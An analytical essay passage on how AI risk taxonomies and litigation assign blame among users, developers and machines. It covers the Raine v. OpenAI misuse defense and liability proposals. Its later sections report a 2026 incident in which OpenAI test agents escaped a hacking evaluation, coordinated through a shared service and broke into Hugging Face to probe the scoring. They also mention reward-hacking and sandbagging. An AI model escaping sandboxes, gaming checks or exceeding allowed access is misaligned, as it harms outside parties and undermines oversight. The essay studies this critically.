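| How the writers introduce malfunctions | Unintended harm, possible even when users mean none | Systems that fail or behave in unexpected, harmful ways |
| What reliability means | Consistently performing an intended function | Working as the developer or user intended |
| What makes a system misaligned | Conflict with the intentions of its developers and users | Conflict with the intentions of developers, users, communities or society, depending on context |
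| Whose decisions shape AI's future | Societies and governments | Developers, governments, communities and individuals |

Some of these changes meet Dobbe's concerns. The introduction to malfunctions no longer refers to users' intentions, and developers now come first in the list of people whose decisions matter.

The 2026 definition of misalignment also covers cases that Google DeepMind's taxonomy leaves out by measuring misalignment against the developer's intent. Under that taxonomy, the invented companion chatbot that gave some users insomnia no longer counted as misaligned once its makers knew about the harm and accepted it. Under the 2026 definition it can, because the harm still goes against the intentions of users and of society. The definition's phrase "depending on the context" leaves open who decides whose intentions apply.

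Other changes shift attention away from the company. The first version of the survey, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), called the first kind of malfunction "product functionality issues". The heading became "reliability issues" in 2025 and "reliability challenges" in 2026. The newer headings no longer imply a seller who can be sued over defects, though the writers may just have preferred a more familiar word. A more substantial change is that the reliability section no longer includes the sentence about releasing products too early, although Bengio and colleagues discuss the pressure to put speed ahead of safety elsewhere. They also say that deciding who is liable for harm from AI agents is a challenge for policymakers, especially when several agents interact and nobody can tell where the failure began.

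The 2026 edition also drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from its scope, and it no longer has a section on the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. Bengio explains that after wide consultation the writers chose to focus on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities and leave broader questions to others, including a new United Nations panel. This division of labor is sensible, but it can make the survey less political by removing several subjects in which company decisions are easy to see, such as whose writing to copy for training data.

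A neutral survey can still describe decisions. In their section on jobs, Bengio and colleagues write that when AI lets firms produce the same output with fewer workers, the firms "may choose to reduce employment or wages". Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, left the employer out of their example of AI layoffs.

### Coding 1,612 risks

The compilers of MIT's repository seek neutrality by a different route, which is to record how other people describe risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, searched for documents that classify AI risks and copied each category into a database. By March 2025 they had 1,612 risks from 65 documents, including *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They sort these by subject, such as privacy or misinformation, and by three facts about cause:

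| Code | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human, AI, other |
| Intent | Is the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional, unintentional, other |
| Timing | When does the risk occur? | Before deployment, after deployment, other |

Each risk gets one answer per question. "Other" covers unclear cases and those that fit more than one answer. One researcher codes each risk, consulting the team when necessary. Coders must follow the source's presentation without interpreting it or guessing at intent. The team left 135 risks uncoded because the sources gave too little information, and discarded 87 that did not meet its definition of a risk.

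As of March 2025, 41 percent of risks had the entity code "AI", 39 percent "human" and 20 percent "other". Slattery and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that "most" risks were presented as caused by AI, but 41 percent is less than half. "AI" also leads "human" by only two percentage points, and with 20 percent coded as "other", slightly different decisions about unclear cases could have reversed the order.

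Slattery and colleagues say that the entity code records which entity, if any, a source presents as the main cause. The 41 percent figure therefore measures how people write about AI, not how often machines cause harm. The code does not measure blame either, since its definition refers to decisions and actions, not duty or fault. It also cannot show whether the literature blames users or companies, because a scammer and a chief executive would both be coded as "human".

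Readers can easily overlook the word "presents". Slattery and colleagues omit it from their table of definitions, where a risk coded "AI" is one that "is caused by a decision or action made by an AI system". Someone who filters the database and sees only the code could reasonably conclude that researchers had found an AI system at fault.

### One insult, two sets of codes

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on posts from internet forums. Its engineers warn that many posts are abusive and that filtering them out would take three weeks. In tests, one reply in 10,000 is abusive. The company expects the chatbot to send 50 million replies a day, so about 5,000 a day would be abusive. A rival is about to launch a similar product, and the managers decide not to wait for the filtering. The following month the chatbot tells a 14-year-old that she is worthless.

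One author writes in a taxonomy that "chatbots may expose users to abusive language". A coder following the rules would classify this as AI, unintentional and after deployment. Another author, describing the same events, writes that "developers may knowingly train models on abusive text to save time". The coder would probably classify this as human, intentional and before deployment. The intent code changes because it depends on whether the outcome was expected, and the managers expected 5,000 abusive replies a day.

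All three answers have changed, although the facts are the same. The coder made no mistake and the author who wrote about chatbots wrote nothing false, but the company's decision no longer appears. If nine authors described the events in terms of the chatbot and one in terms of the developers, the database would contain nine risks from AI and one from people.

Slattery and colleagues suggest a similar use for the database, in which readers could separate sources that discuss training AI on toxic content from sources that discuss AI showing toxic content to users. This helps someone comparing stages at which to intervene. But the toxic training and the toxic output may be two stages of one failure, and a company that wants to avoid the output has to change the training.

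The team has good reasons for its rule. If coders had corrected every source that seemed to understate a company's responsibility, the totals would reflect the coders' politics, and nobody could use them to study how the literature describes risk. Recording the descriptions faithfully also gives critics some of their best evidence.

The figures on subject matter are especially useful for judging the third reply, that the taxonomies already cover corporate conduct. Of the 65 documents, 71 percent discuss malicious actors and misuse, but only 21 percent discuss competitive dynamics among developers or states. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the AI race a chapter, so the reply works for them, but most risk classifications do not mention it. Some related subjects are covered more often, with 41 percent of the documents discussing the concentration of power and 30 percent discussing failures of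 governance.

A subject's description can also be fairer than its title. Under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", Slattery and colleagues add that people may introduce the behavior while designing the system. But under "overreliance and unsafe use", they begin with users who trust AI or treat it as human, and do not mention companies that design chatbots to seem human.

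### Whether saying nothing about responsibility is neutral

There is a good case for leaving responsibility out of the International AI Safety Report. Its advisory panel includes experts nominated by countries with legal systems as different as China's and Germany's. They may agree on how often a model gives dangerous advice without agreeing on who should be liable for it, and taking a position on liability could lose the report some governments' support. The report's experts can also make recommendations elsewhere. Dobbe notes that Bengio chaired a working group on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI while chairing the report.

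But writers can describe what people did without assigning blame. The National Transportation Safety Board does not assign fault either, yet its account of the Uber crash includes the company's decisions about staffing and supervision. Readers have the facts they need to blame Uber or defend it.

Both editions of the International AI Safety Report are less consistent about this. Bengio and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in a box about companies that added safeguards to new models. But they attribute a chatbot's message to a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", to an early version of "one leading general-purpose AI chatbot". That was Microsoft's Bing, which Hendrycks and colleagues name. Both editions also list the invention of a discount fare for bereaved passengers as an example of hallucination, without naming the airline, Air Canada. In 2024 a Canadian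 tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate the passenger, rejecting what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

This does not look like systematic protection of companies, since the 2026 edition also names OpenAI's o3 as a model that considered deliberately doing badly on a test. Still, naming Microsoft and Air Canada would have added facts without adding judgments, and the tribunal's decision shows that the airline's identity mattered. People who learn only that an AI system failed do not reliably think about the company behind it. The mock jurors, for example, shifted the machine's share of fault to users and victims.

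The survey's central idea, the "evidence dilemma", also involves a political choice about which arrangement to treat as normal. Policymakers may impose useless rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. This is true, but it describes a system in which companies release AI unless a government finds a reason to intervene. Under the safety-case approach that Bengio also describes, the developer would have to produce the evidence before release, and much of the uncertainty would be the developer's problem. A writer who describes only the policymaker's dilemma has provisionally treated the first system as normal.

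Adding a fourth code to the repository for who could have decided differently would be a partial remedy. The options would be user, developer, deployer, government and "not stated". Saeri and Graham, who worked on the repository, later did something comparable in their survey of experts. Coders could keep their rule of following each source. Many entries would presumably be coded "not stated", and the proportion of these would test the blame-shifting charge better than quotations from any one taxonomy.

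## When developers say "misuse": usage policies, a liability shield and a court case

The second reply is that safeguards against misuse are the developer's job. Taxonomy authors can say this with little legal risk. Developers also use the word "misuse" in contracts and court filings, where it affects who is liable for a harm and usually means that the user did something wrong.

### Who decides what counts as misuse

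A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is the part of a developer's terms that lists what people may not do with its models. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) counted 127 different restrictions in the policies 30 developers had in April 2024. Anthropic had 69 and OpenAI 46, while the Technology Innovation Institute, a laboratory in Abu Dhabi, had six. Twenty-six policies prohibited misinformation and 26 prohibited harassment, but only seven explicitly mentioned weapons.

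Some of these restrictions mainly protect the developer. Twenty-two of the 30 companies barred customers from using a model to train other models or build a competing service. Companies can also turn misuse into permitted use by editing their policies. OpenAI reportedly deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. This matters for Google DeepMind's taxonomy because Shah and colleagues define misuse as going against the developer's intent, and the developer's policy is the obvious place for an outsider to look for that intent.

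Klyman argues that usage policies shift responsibility and liability from developers to users. Meta's license for its Llama models, for instance, requires users to cover Meta against third-party claims over their use of the models. Klyman thinks such terms may restrain companies, which worry about lawsuits, but will hardly change how ordinary people behave. Klyman also thinks some users cannot reasonably carry this burden. A company might fairly hold someone responsible for maliciously spreading self-harm material, for example, but not a vulnerable person who turns to a model for help.

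The same study also has evidence for the second reply. Developers use their lists of forbidden uses to decide what to remove from training data and what to teach a model to refuse, so the lists are partly specifications for their own work. But developers rarely disclose how they enforce the lists, and those that let people download their models have few ways to see how the models are used.

Some of the policies in the study have since changed. OpenAI, for example, put its products under a single usage policy in October 2025. Klyman noted that neither the EU's AI Act nor the voluntary promises companies had made to the US government required them to enforce their policies. The EU has since added a code of practice that comes closer to requiring this. A company has also used its policies as part of its defense after a user's death, which Klyman's example of the vulnerable user anticipated.

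### A shield against misuse claims

One proposal would write the distinction between misuse and other harms into liability law. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that governments authorize private bodies to certify developers of the most advanced AI. Participation would be voluntary. Developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or loss) when a customer's misuse caused the harm. Several certifiers could compete on cost and method, under government oversight meant to stop them from competing by being lenient.

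Ball's main reason is that AI, like electricity or the telephone network, is becoming a platform for nearly everything else. If a criminal defrauds thousands of people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. Ball points out that many of these industries are heavily regulated, and argues that statutes and regulators handle misuse of such technologies better than juries do.

The comparison is weakest on the most important point, the company's control over what is said. A chatbot may write the fraudster's words, whereas a phone company only carries them. The chatbot's maker has also trained it to recognize and refuse some requests, and a phone company has no similar control over what callers say.

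A second reason concerns foreseeability, since liability often depends on whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm. Ball doubts that this test can limit liability when the product is intelligence, which people use for every kind of wrongdoing. This is a real difficulty for rare and ingenious crimes, but less so for phishing emails, which every large developer expects.

Ball also thinks the tort system works badly. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they give other courts little guidance. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half the money reaches victims. In a federal program for people injured by vaccines, about 85 percent does. This comparison is a good argument for a compensation fund, but protection from lawsuits does not by itself pay anyone. In the invented case of the loosened phishing filter, the forty people who lost their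 savings could sue only a fraudster who has probably disappeared.

Ball does not deny that developers should prevent misuse. The paper lists tasks such as monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick, for which it says "only a frontier model developer could take primary responsibility". Someone can therefore accept the second reply in full and still want to protect the developer from paying when its safeguards fail. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, proposed strict liability under the category of malicious use. Both positions are compatible with calling misuse a category of risk that developers must address.

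Ball's liability shield would cover software but not cars or robots, and it would not affect civil rights or consumer protection law. The eight states' suits against OpenAI, which are mainly about the company's safety claims, might well survive it. Ball also accepts that OpenAI should probably face liability if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

With that last concession, a lot of money would depend on whether an incident counts as misuse or misalignment. Suppose an AI system robs a bank. If a customer told it to, the certified developer is protected, but if the system decided to do it alone, the developer may owe the bank millions. The Zonda bank story in which the user asked only for money falls between these cases. The developer's lawyers would call it misuse, the bank's lawyers would call it misalignment, and a court would have to decide. A law like the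 one Ball proposes would also defeat the first reply, because the categories would determine who could be sued as well as sorting causes and remedies.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and said that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide.

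In a court filing on November 25, 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company added, in a passage quoted by Futurism, that if anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" or other improper use of the chatbot. *USA* (Booth, 2025), an extract from a Guardian article, reports that OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, and a clause telling users not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of information.

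The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing. He said OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else, and that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

The misuse argument may partly reflect legal convention, since defendants usually list every defense they might want rather than risk losing the ones they leave out. The sentence about misuse also begins with a condition. OpenAI's other arguments have more to do with what happened. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claims that the chatbot had pointed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had worked around its safeguards. OpenAI's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), expresses sympathy and says the complaint quoted selectively from the chats, but does not use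 the word "misuse".

Still, "misuse" in OpenAI's filing refers to a distressed teenager breaking the terms of use, while taxonomy authors use the word for deliberate harm done with AI by terrorists, hackers and fraudsters. The Decoder also reports that an OpenAI developer had described the model involved, GPT-4o, as insufficiently aligned. If so, someone at the company had classified the model's faults as misalignment while its lawyers were preparing to plead misuse.

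No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defense yet. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' suit with others alleging that ChatGPT caused severe mental health harms, so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases. In August another judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix reported in October that lawyers had filed four more suits that they expected to join the group.

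The case may end without a verdict, as its nearest precedent did. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal case in Florida about another company's chatbot, the judge let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead in May 2025 but left open whether a chatbot is a "product". The parties then settled, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

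### Misuse that a maker should expect

American product liability law has long required manufacturers to make their products reasonably safe for the ways people can be expected to use them, including some wrong ways. For example, people stand on kitchen chairs to change light bulbs. If a chair collapses under someone doing this, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that chairs are meant for sitting.

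Under California's standard jury instructions, a company that blames misuse must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what the company pays. If the person on the chair had $100,000 in losses and a jury found them 30 percent at fault for leaning too far, they would collect $70,000.

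This explains why OpenAI's lawyers wrote "unforeseeable use" next to "misuse", since "misuse" alone would be a much weaker defense. It also means that a usage policy can hurt the defense, because a company that forbids requests for advice about self-harm has plainly thought of them. The claim that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times also suggests that OpenAI foresaw such conversations, because the chatbot could do this only if somebody had prepared it for them.

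OpenAI can concede all of this and still win the case. The family has to prove that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate, and that this contributed to the death. A company might foresee a danger, take every reasonable precaution and fail to prevent it. Whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable depends on the chat records, which it gave to the court under seal, and on what the company knew when it released GPT-4o.

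The limitation clause is unlikely to help with the strict liability claims. According to Ball's history of tort law, manufacturers in the first half of the twentieth century could often rely on broad disclaimers in their contracts. American courts developed strict product liability partly to get around these disclaimers, and California courts have generally not let manufacturers disclaim it when a product injures someone. Terms of use bring back the older approach, and would have more force if a court decided that a chatbot is a service and not a product. Products are traditionally defined as tangible property, a definition that ChatGPT does not fit well. Even if a court treated ChatGPT as a service, the Raines could pursue their negligence claims.

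Harm is harder for a developer to foresee when the user hurts other people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a woman's suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The taxonomies would call this misuse too, and the company's argument is stronger here than in the Raine case, but it concerns only one gunman. With hundreds of millions of users, a developer can be nearly certain that a few are planning violence, and can test how its chatbot responds to such users without knowing who they are. A duty to warn the victims would require some knowledge of the particular person, but a duty to design the chatbot sensibly would not.

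Just as developers can blame users for misuse, they can blame the machine for misalignment. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system sends out other AI agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The agents can't be sued, the user asked for something innocent, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the system's autonomy then shields the people behind it. They want courts to treat how the system pursues goals, predicts results and guards against harm as evidence of the choices people made in building it.

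California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law allows other defenses, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a company can still argue that the user was to blame.

### Rules that make misuse the developer's duty

Lawmakers have also used the same categories to impose duties on companies. The EU's AI Act lists intentional misuse and problems of control among the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and requires their makers to assess and reduce such risks. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.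 California's SB 53, signed into law two months later, relies mainly on disclosure.

| | EU code, safety and security chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Harms covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks the company identifies | Incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage |
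| Main duties | Define acceptable risk in advance; test models, normally with outside evaluators; use safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them; report to the EU's AI Office | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act | $1 million per violation, in a suit by the attorney general |

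The code is the best legal support for the second reply. Opponents of SB 1047 complained in 2024 that developers might have to pay when somebody else bypassed a model's safeguards. Under the code, developers are responsible for making those safeguards hard to bypass. The maximum European fine for Google's parent company would be 3 percent of revenue, or about 10.5 billion dollars based on 2024 figures. That is more than ten thousand times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The European Commission gained the power to impose such fines only in August 2026.

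SB 53 covers dangers that taxonomy readers would recognize, including models that give expert help with a biological weapon, commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developer's control. A company can break this law by publishing a false account of how it manages such risks, no matter who commits the eventual crime.

Neither set of rules would do much for a family like the Raines. SB 53 is meant for catastrophes, so one death falls far below its threshold. The European code requires a company to report even a single death as a serious incident if its model led to it, but the fines go to public budgets. California's SB 243, a separate law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets people injured by a violation sue. But it took effect in January 2026, after Adam Raine's death, and whether ChatGPT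 counts as a companion chatbot is debatable.

The duties are therefore strictest for the severe harms that Google DeepMind's taxonomy covers in detail. For ordinary harms, people mostly depend on the courts, where developers can still raise "misuse" as a defense.

### How far taxonomy authors are answerable

Manufacturers were blaming injuries on misuse long before anyone classified the risks of AI, and OpenAI's filing relied on its terms of use, so the defense did not come from taxonomy authors. OpenAI would probably have said the same thing about Adam Raine if Hendrycks, Shah, Segerie and their colleagues had not written their taxonomies.

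Taxonomy authors could object to this use of "misuse" based on their own categories. Nearly all their examples of misuse involve someone deliberately using AI to harm others. A vulnerable person who asks a chatbot about self-harm isn't doing that, and a chatbot that responds badly fits better under misalignment or mistakes. None of these authors seems to have objected publicly. Academics have no particular duty to comment on lawsuits, but people who write safety taxonomies inside AI companies might at least ask their companies' lawyers to use the word more carefully.

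The rule about foreseeable misuse suggests that the authors, too, should answer for misreadings they could have expected and easily prevented. It was hard to predict in 2023 that a company would say "misuse" about a child, but easy to predict that companies would quote the word when criminals used their products. One sentence could prevent that misreading by saying that a harm can be misuse and still be the developer's fault if the developer should have foreseen it.

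By this standard, Hendrycks and colleagues are the least open to the charge of blame-shifting, since their chapter on malicious use argues for holding developers liable. Shah and colleagues are somewhat more open to it. They give the developer nearly all the work, but they define misuse by the developer's intent and do not say what follows when the developer does the work badly. Grey and Segerie are the most open to it, because a defense lawyer could quote their phrase about "primary responsibility" verbatim.

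## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents: misalignment, accident or company failure?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped during tests of the companies' own models and broken into other organizations' computers. Neither company could blame a customer for breaking the terms of use, so the remaining explanations were misaligned models, an accident or a failure by the companies.

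### The attack on Hugging Face

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how good the model is at hacking. In one of its tests, ExploitGym, an AI agent has to break into a flawed piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag. In July OpenAI ran this test with the agents confined to sealed-off virtual computers. It had removed the safeguards that block hacking in its products to see the models' full abilities. Most of the trouble came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

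The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Some of the agents' tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began leaving one another messages through a shared service meant only to supply them with software. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, where agents took internal credentials and downloaded private code.

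OpenAI's technical report describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to cheat by finding answers online. METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring worked. They already had a shortcut to the right flag, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scoring software would disqualify anyone who used it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check into its version of the test, so the shortcut would have worked.

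Some agents recognized that they had strayed from their assignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then noted that the goal was a solution.

### What OpenAI's staff saw first

OpenAI's technical report contains most of what the public knows about the company's own conduct before the attack:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
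|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | Did not get this to the people who later led the July 5 response |
| June 27 | An alert, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Signs that an intruder controlled the shared service | Took it offline, revoked credentials and closed the known hole |
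| July 7 | The repaired service | Resumed the tests |
| July 19 | Another alert | Stopped the tests, and the next day connected them to Hugging Face |

The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming, and broke into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. OpenAI says the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board, but by its own account, staff who handled the June alert had already found one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the report as showing that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, conceding that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

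The break-ins were an accident in the sense Steven Byrnes defended in the 2023 argument, since nobody at OpenAI wanted them. They also resemble Three Mile Island, where an engineer's earlier warning about the same mistake went unheeded. Resuming on July 7 was not absurd, because staff had repaired the fault they knew about, but they had not dealt with the agents' habit of looking for faults.

### One event in four taxonomies

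The next table applies four sets of definitions as written. Their authors might place the attack differently.

| Taxonomy | Category | Facts that decide it | Company decisions it brings out | Company decisions it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Rogue AIs and organizational risks | Agents went beyond their task; staff let the tests continue after warnings | Unheeded alerts and poor communication, if the reader uses the organizational category | Both of these, if the reader stops at "rogue AIs" |
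| Critch and Russell (TASRA) | "Bigger than expected" or willful indifference | Whether OpenAI expected the research model to endanger outsiders | Going ahead despite what staff knew | How OpenAI trained the model |
| Google DeepMind | Misalignment | Nobody asked for the attack, and some agents noted that it was outside their task | Training, permissions and monitoring | Resuming the tests |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Malfunction | The system behaved in an unexpected and harmful way | None in the definition itself | All of them, unless the reader turns to the chapter on risk management |

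Under all four taxonomies, the break-ins were not misuse because, as KQED put it, "The models were told to hack. They were not told to leave the building." Beyond that, the relevant evidence depends on the category.

The answers to Critch and Russell's questions depend most on the company's files. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so a defender could say that the company did not expect it to affect society. The attack would then fall under "bigger than expected", along with Critch and Russell's story of the leaked hate speech. If OpenAI's staff did expect a substantial danger to outsiders and went ahead, the attack would instead count as willful indifference. A reader might object that an attack on one platform is too small for a taxonomy of harms to whole societies.

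The International AI Safety Report has the opposite problem, because its word "unexpected" settles a disputed question in the company's favor. The company's staff had traced suspicious activity to the same test two weeks before agents reached Hugging Face's servers. They may not have expected an attack on another company, but they had seen agents get around the test's limits.

The Center for AI Safety's categories give the fullest picture of the break-ins if the reader uses two of them. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably use both, given their story of the overruled chief risk officer. But a journalist or a lawyer could use only one, and "Rogue AIs" makes a better headline. Luccioni and LaCroix complained about this in the case of the break-ins.

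### Whom "misalignment" points to

The second reply predicts that calling the attack misalignment will lead back to the developer, because alignment is the developer's job. OpenAI's report largely supports this, describing how the company's own training encouraged the behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no tool for doing so. It took control of the computer it was running on and changed the post's time that way, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. The tasks it sets itself include better rewards, wider monitoring and clear limits for stopping a run.

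OpenAI's experiments also make it harder to blame the agents alone. In preliminary tests, their tendency to attack systems outside the exercise fell by more than 99 percent when the company gave them the instructions and software setup from one of its commercial products. OpenAI had good reason to remove the filters that block hacking, since it cannot measure a skill that it prevents the model from using. It is less clear why measuring that skill required weaker instructions about staying inside the exercise.

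So OpenAI's report, even where it uses the word "misalignment", sets out plenty for OpenAI to do, but it tells readers less about who was responsible in June and July. It identifies people by role, such as "on-call response staff" and the leaders of the July response. It describes the most consequential decision only by saying that evaluation workloads "resumed on July 7", without saying who restarted them. The shorter post is clearer, because "we restarted" attributes the decision to OpenAI. OpenAI also plans to clarify who has the right to pause or end a test when a model misbehaves, which suggests that this had been unclear.

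Knowing which managers approved these tests, what they had heard about the events of May, and whether anyone argued for a longer pause would be more useful than knowing who was on call on June 27. Publishing that person's name would risk repeating the Uber case, where the only criminal penalty fell on the operator in the car.

METR was in a good position to ask, but OpenAI limited its investigation to the agents' behavior between June 26 and July 13. This excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR wrote that it had disclosed any redaction important to its conclusions. METR praised OpenAI's openness and took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some judgment calls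 in the drafting.

The independent account therefore describes in detail what the machines did, but OpenAI supplied the account of its own conduct. The NTSB, by contrast, decided for itself to examine Uber's staffing and supervision. Treating the attack as a "misalignment incident" makes OpenAI's narrower scope look natural, because the model then seems the obvious thing to investigate. This is better evidence for the blame-shifting charge than anything in the report's wording.

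### California's version

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It blames OpenAI for testing models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, despite knowing they were dangerous, and for a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

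The state is suing under two old areas of law, unfair competition and public nuisance. For the first, it alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its safeguards. That claim depends on what the company promised and what was true. For the second, it alleges that the company's testing endangers the public. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

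Neither claim requires a judge to decide whether the agents were misaligned, rogue or malfunctioning. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a press release from the California Attorney General's Office, uses the neutral term "cybersecurity incidents" while blaming OpenAI for them. Other states have also done without these categories. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, blamed the company while still mentioning what the machine did. She said that OpenAI "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office.

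The lawsuit depends on the facts that the misalignment category covers. The state argues that OpenAI knew its models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete tasks. The more thoroughly OpenAI documented this behavior beforehand, the harder it is to call the attack a surprise, much as a usage policy can weaken a misuse defense.

OpenAI's technical report shows the difficulty. It describes cheating on tasks as a long-standing problem that the company has studied extensively, and the attack as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Both may be true. Even if the attack surprised OpenAI, the company could still have been careless, because it already knew about the cheating.

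The allegations have weak points. The state says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble, but ignoring a known sign looks like recklessness, while missing one looks more like negligence. The state also says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's report, the company's own alert came first, and the company then contacted Hugging Face and matched the stolen credentials. Either way, Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion days earlier.

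The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to state officials that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If those cases were at all like this one, it would be wrong to call such incidents "rare". But the cases may have ranged from trivial to serious, and the state says OpenAI refused to give it the details.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said that since July OpenAI had published reports and strengthened safeguards, among other steps, and added, "We take misalignment seriously".

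This is a company's version of the second reply. OpenAI accepts that misalignment is its job, and the steps are real. But the state is asking about June and July, and Pusateri's answer is about the future. De and colleagues found the same imbalance in AI companies' safety documents.

The remark about every major lab is a structural argument, and Anthropic's disclosures give it some factual support. But American courts have long been wary of accepting this kind of argument as an excuse. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner whose boats missed storm warnings because they had no working radios pointed out that most other tugs had none either. The appeals court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. The state's point is that a laboratory has reason to expect a problem that every laboratory has. Blaming the agents themselves would probably help OpenAI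 even less, since California's AB 316 limits that defense.

Bonta's lawyers also object that businesses and members of the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments, an issue mostly missing from the technical reports. OpenAI's plan leaves decisions about future tests to its own staff, an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI should run a test that might reach Hugging Face's servers. A judge could give outsiders some say by ordering conditions on testing, but the order would apply to only one company.

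### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

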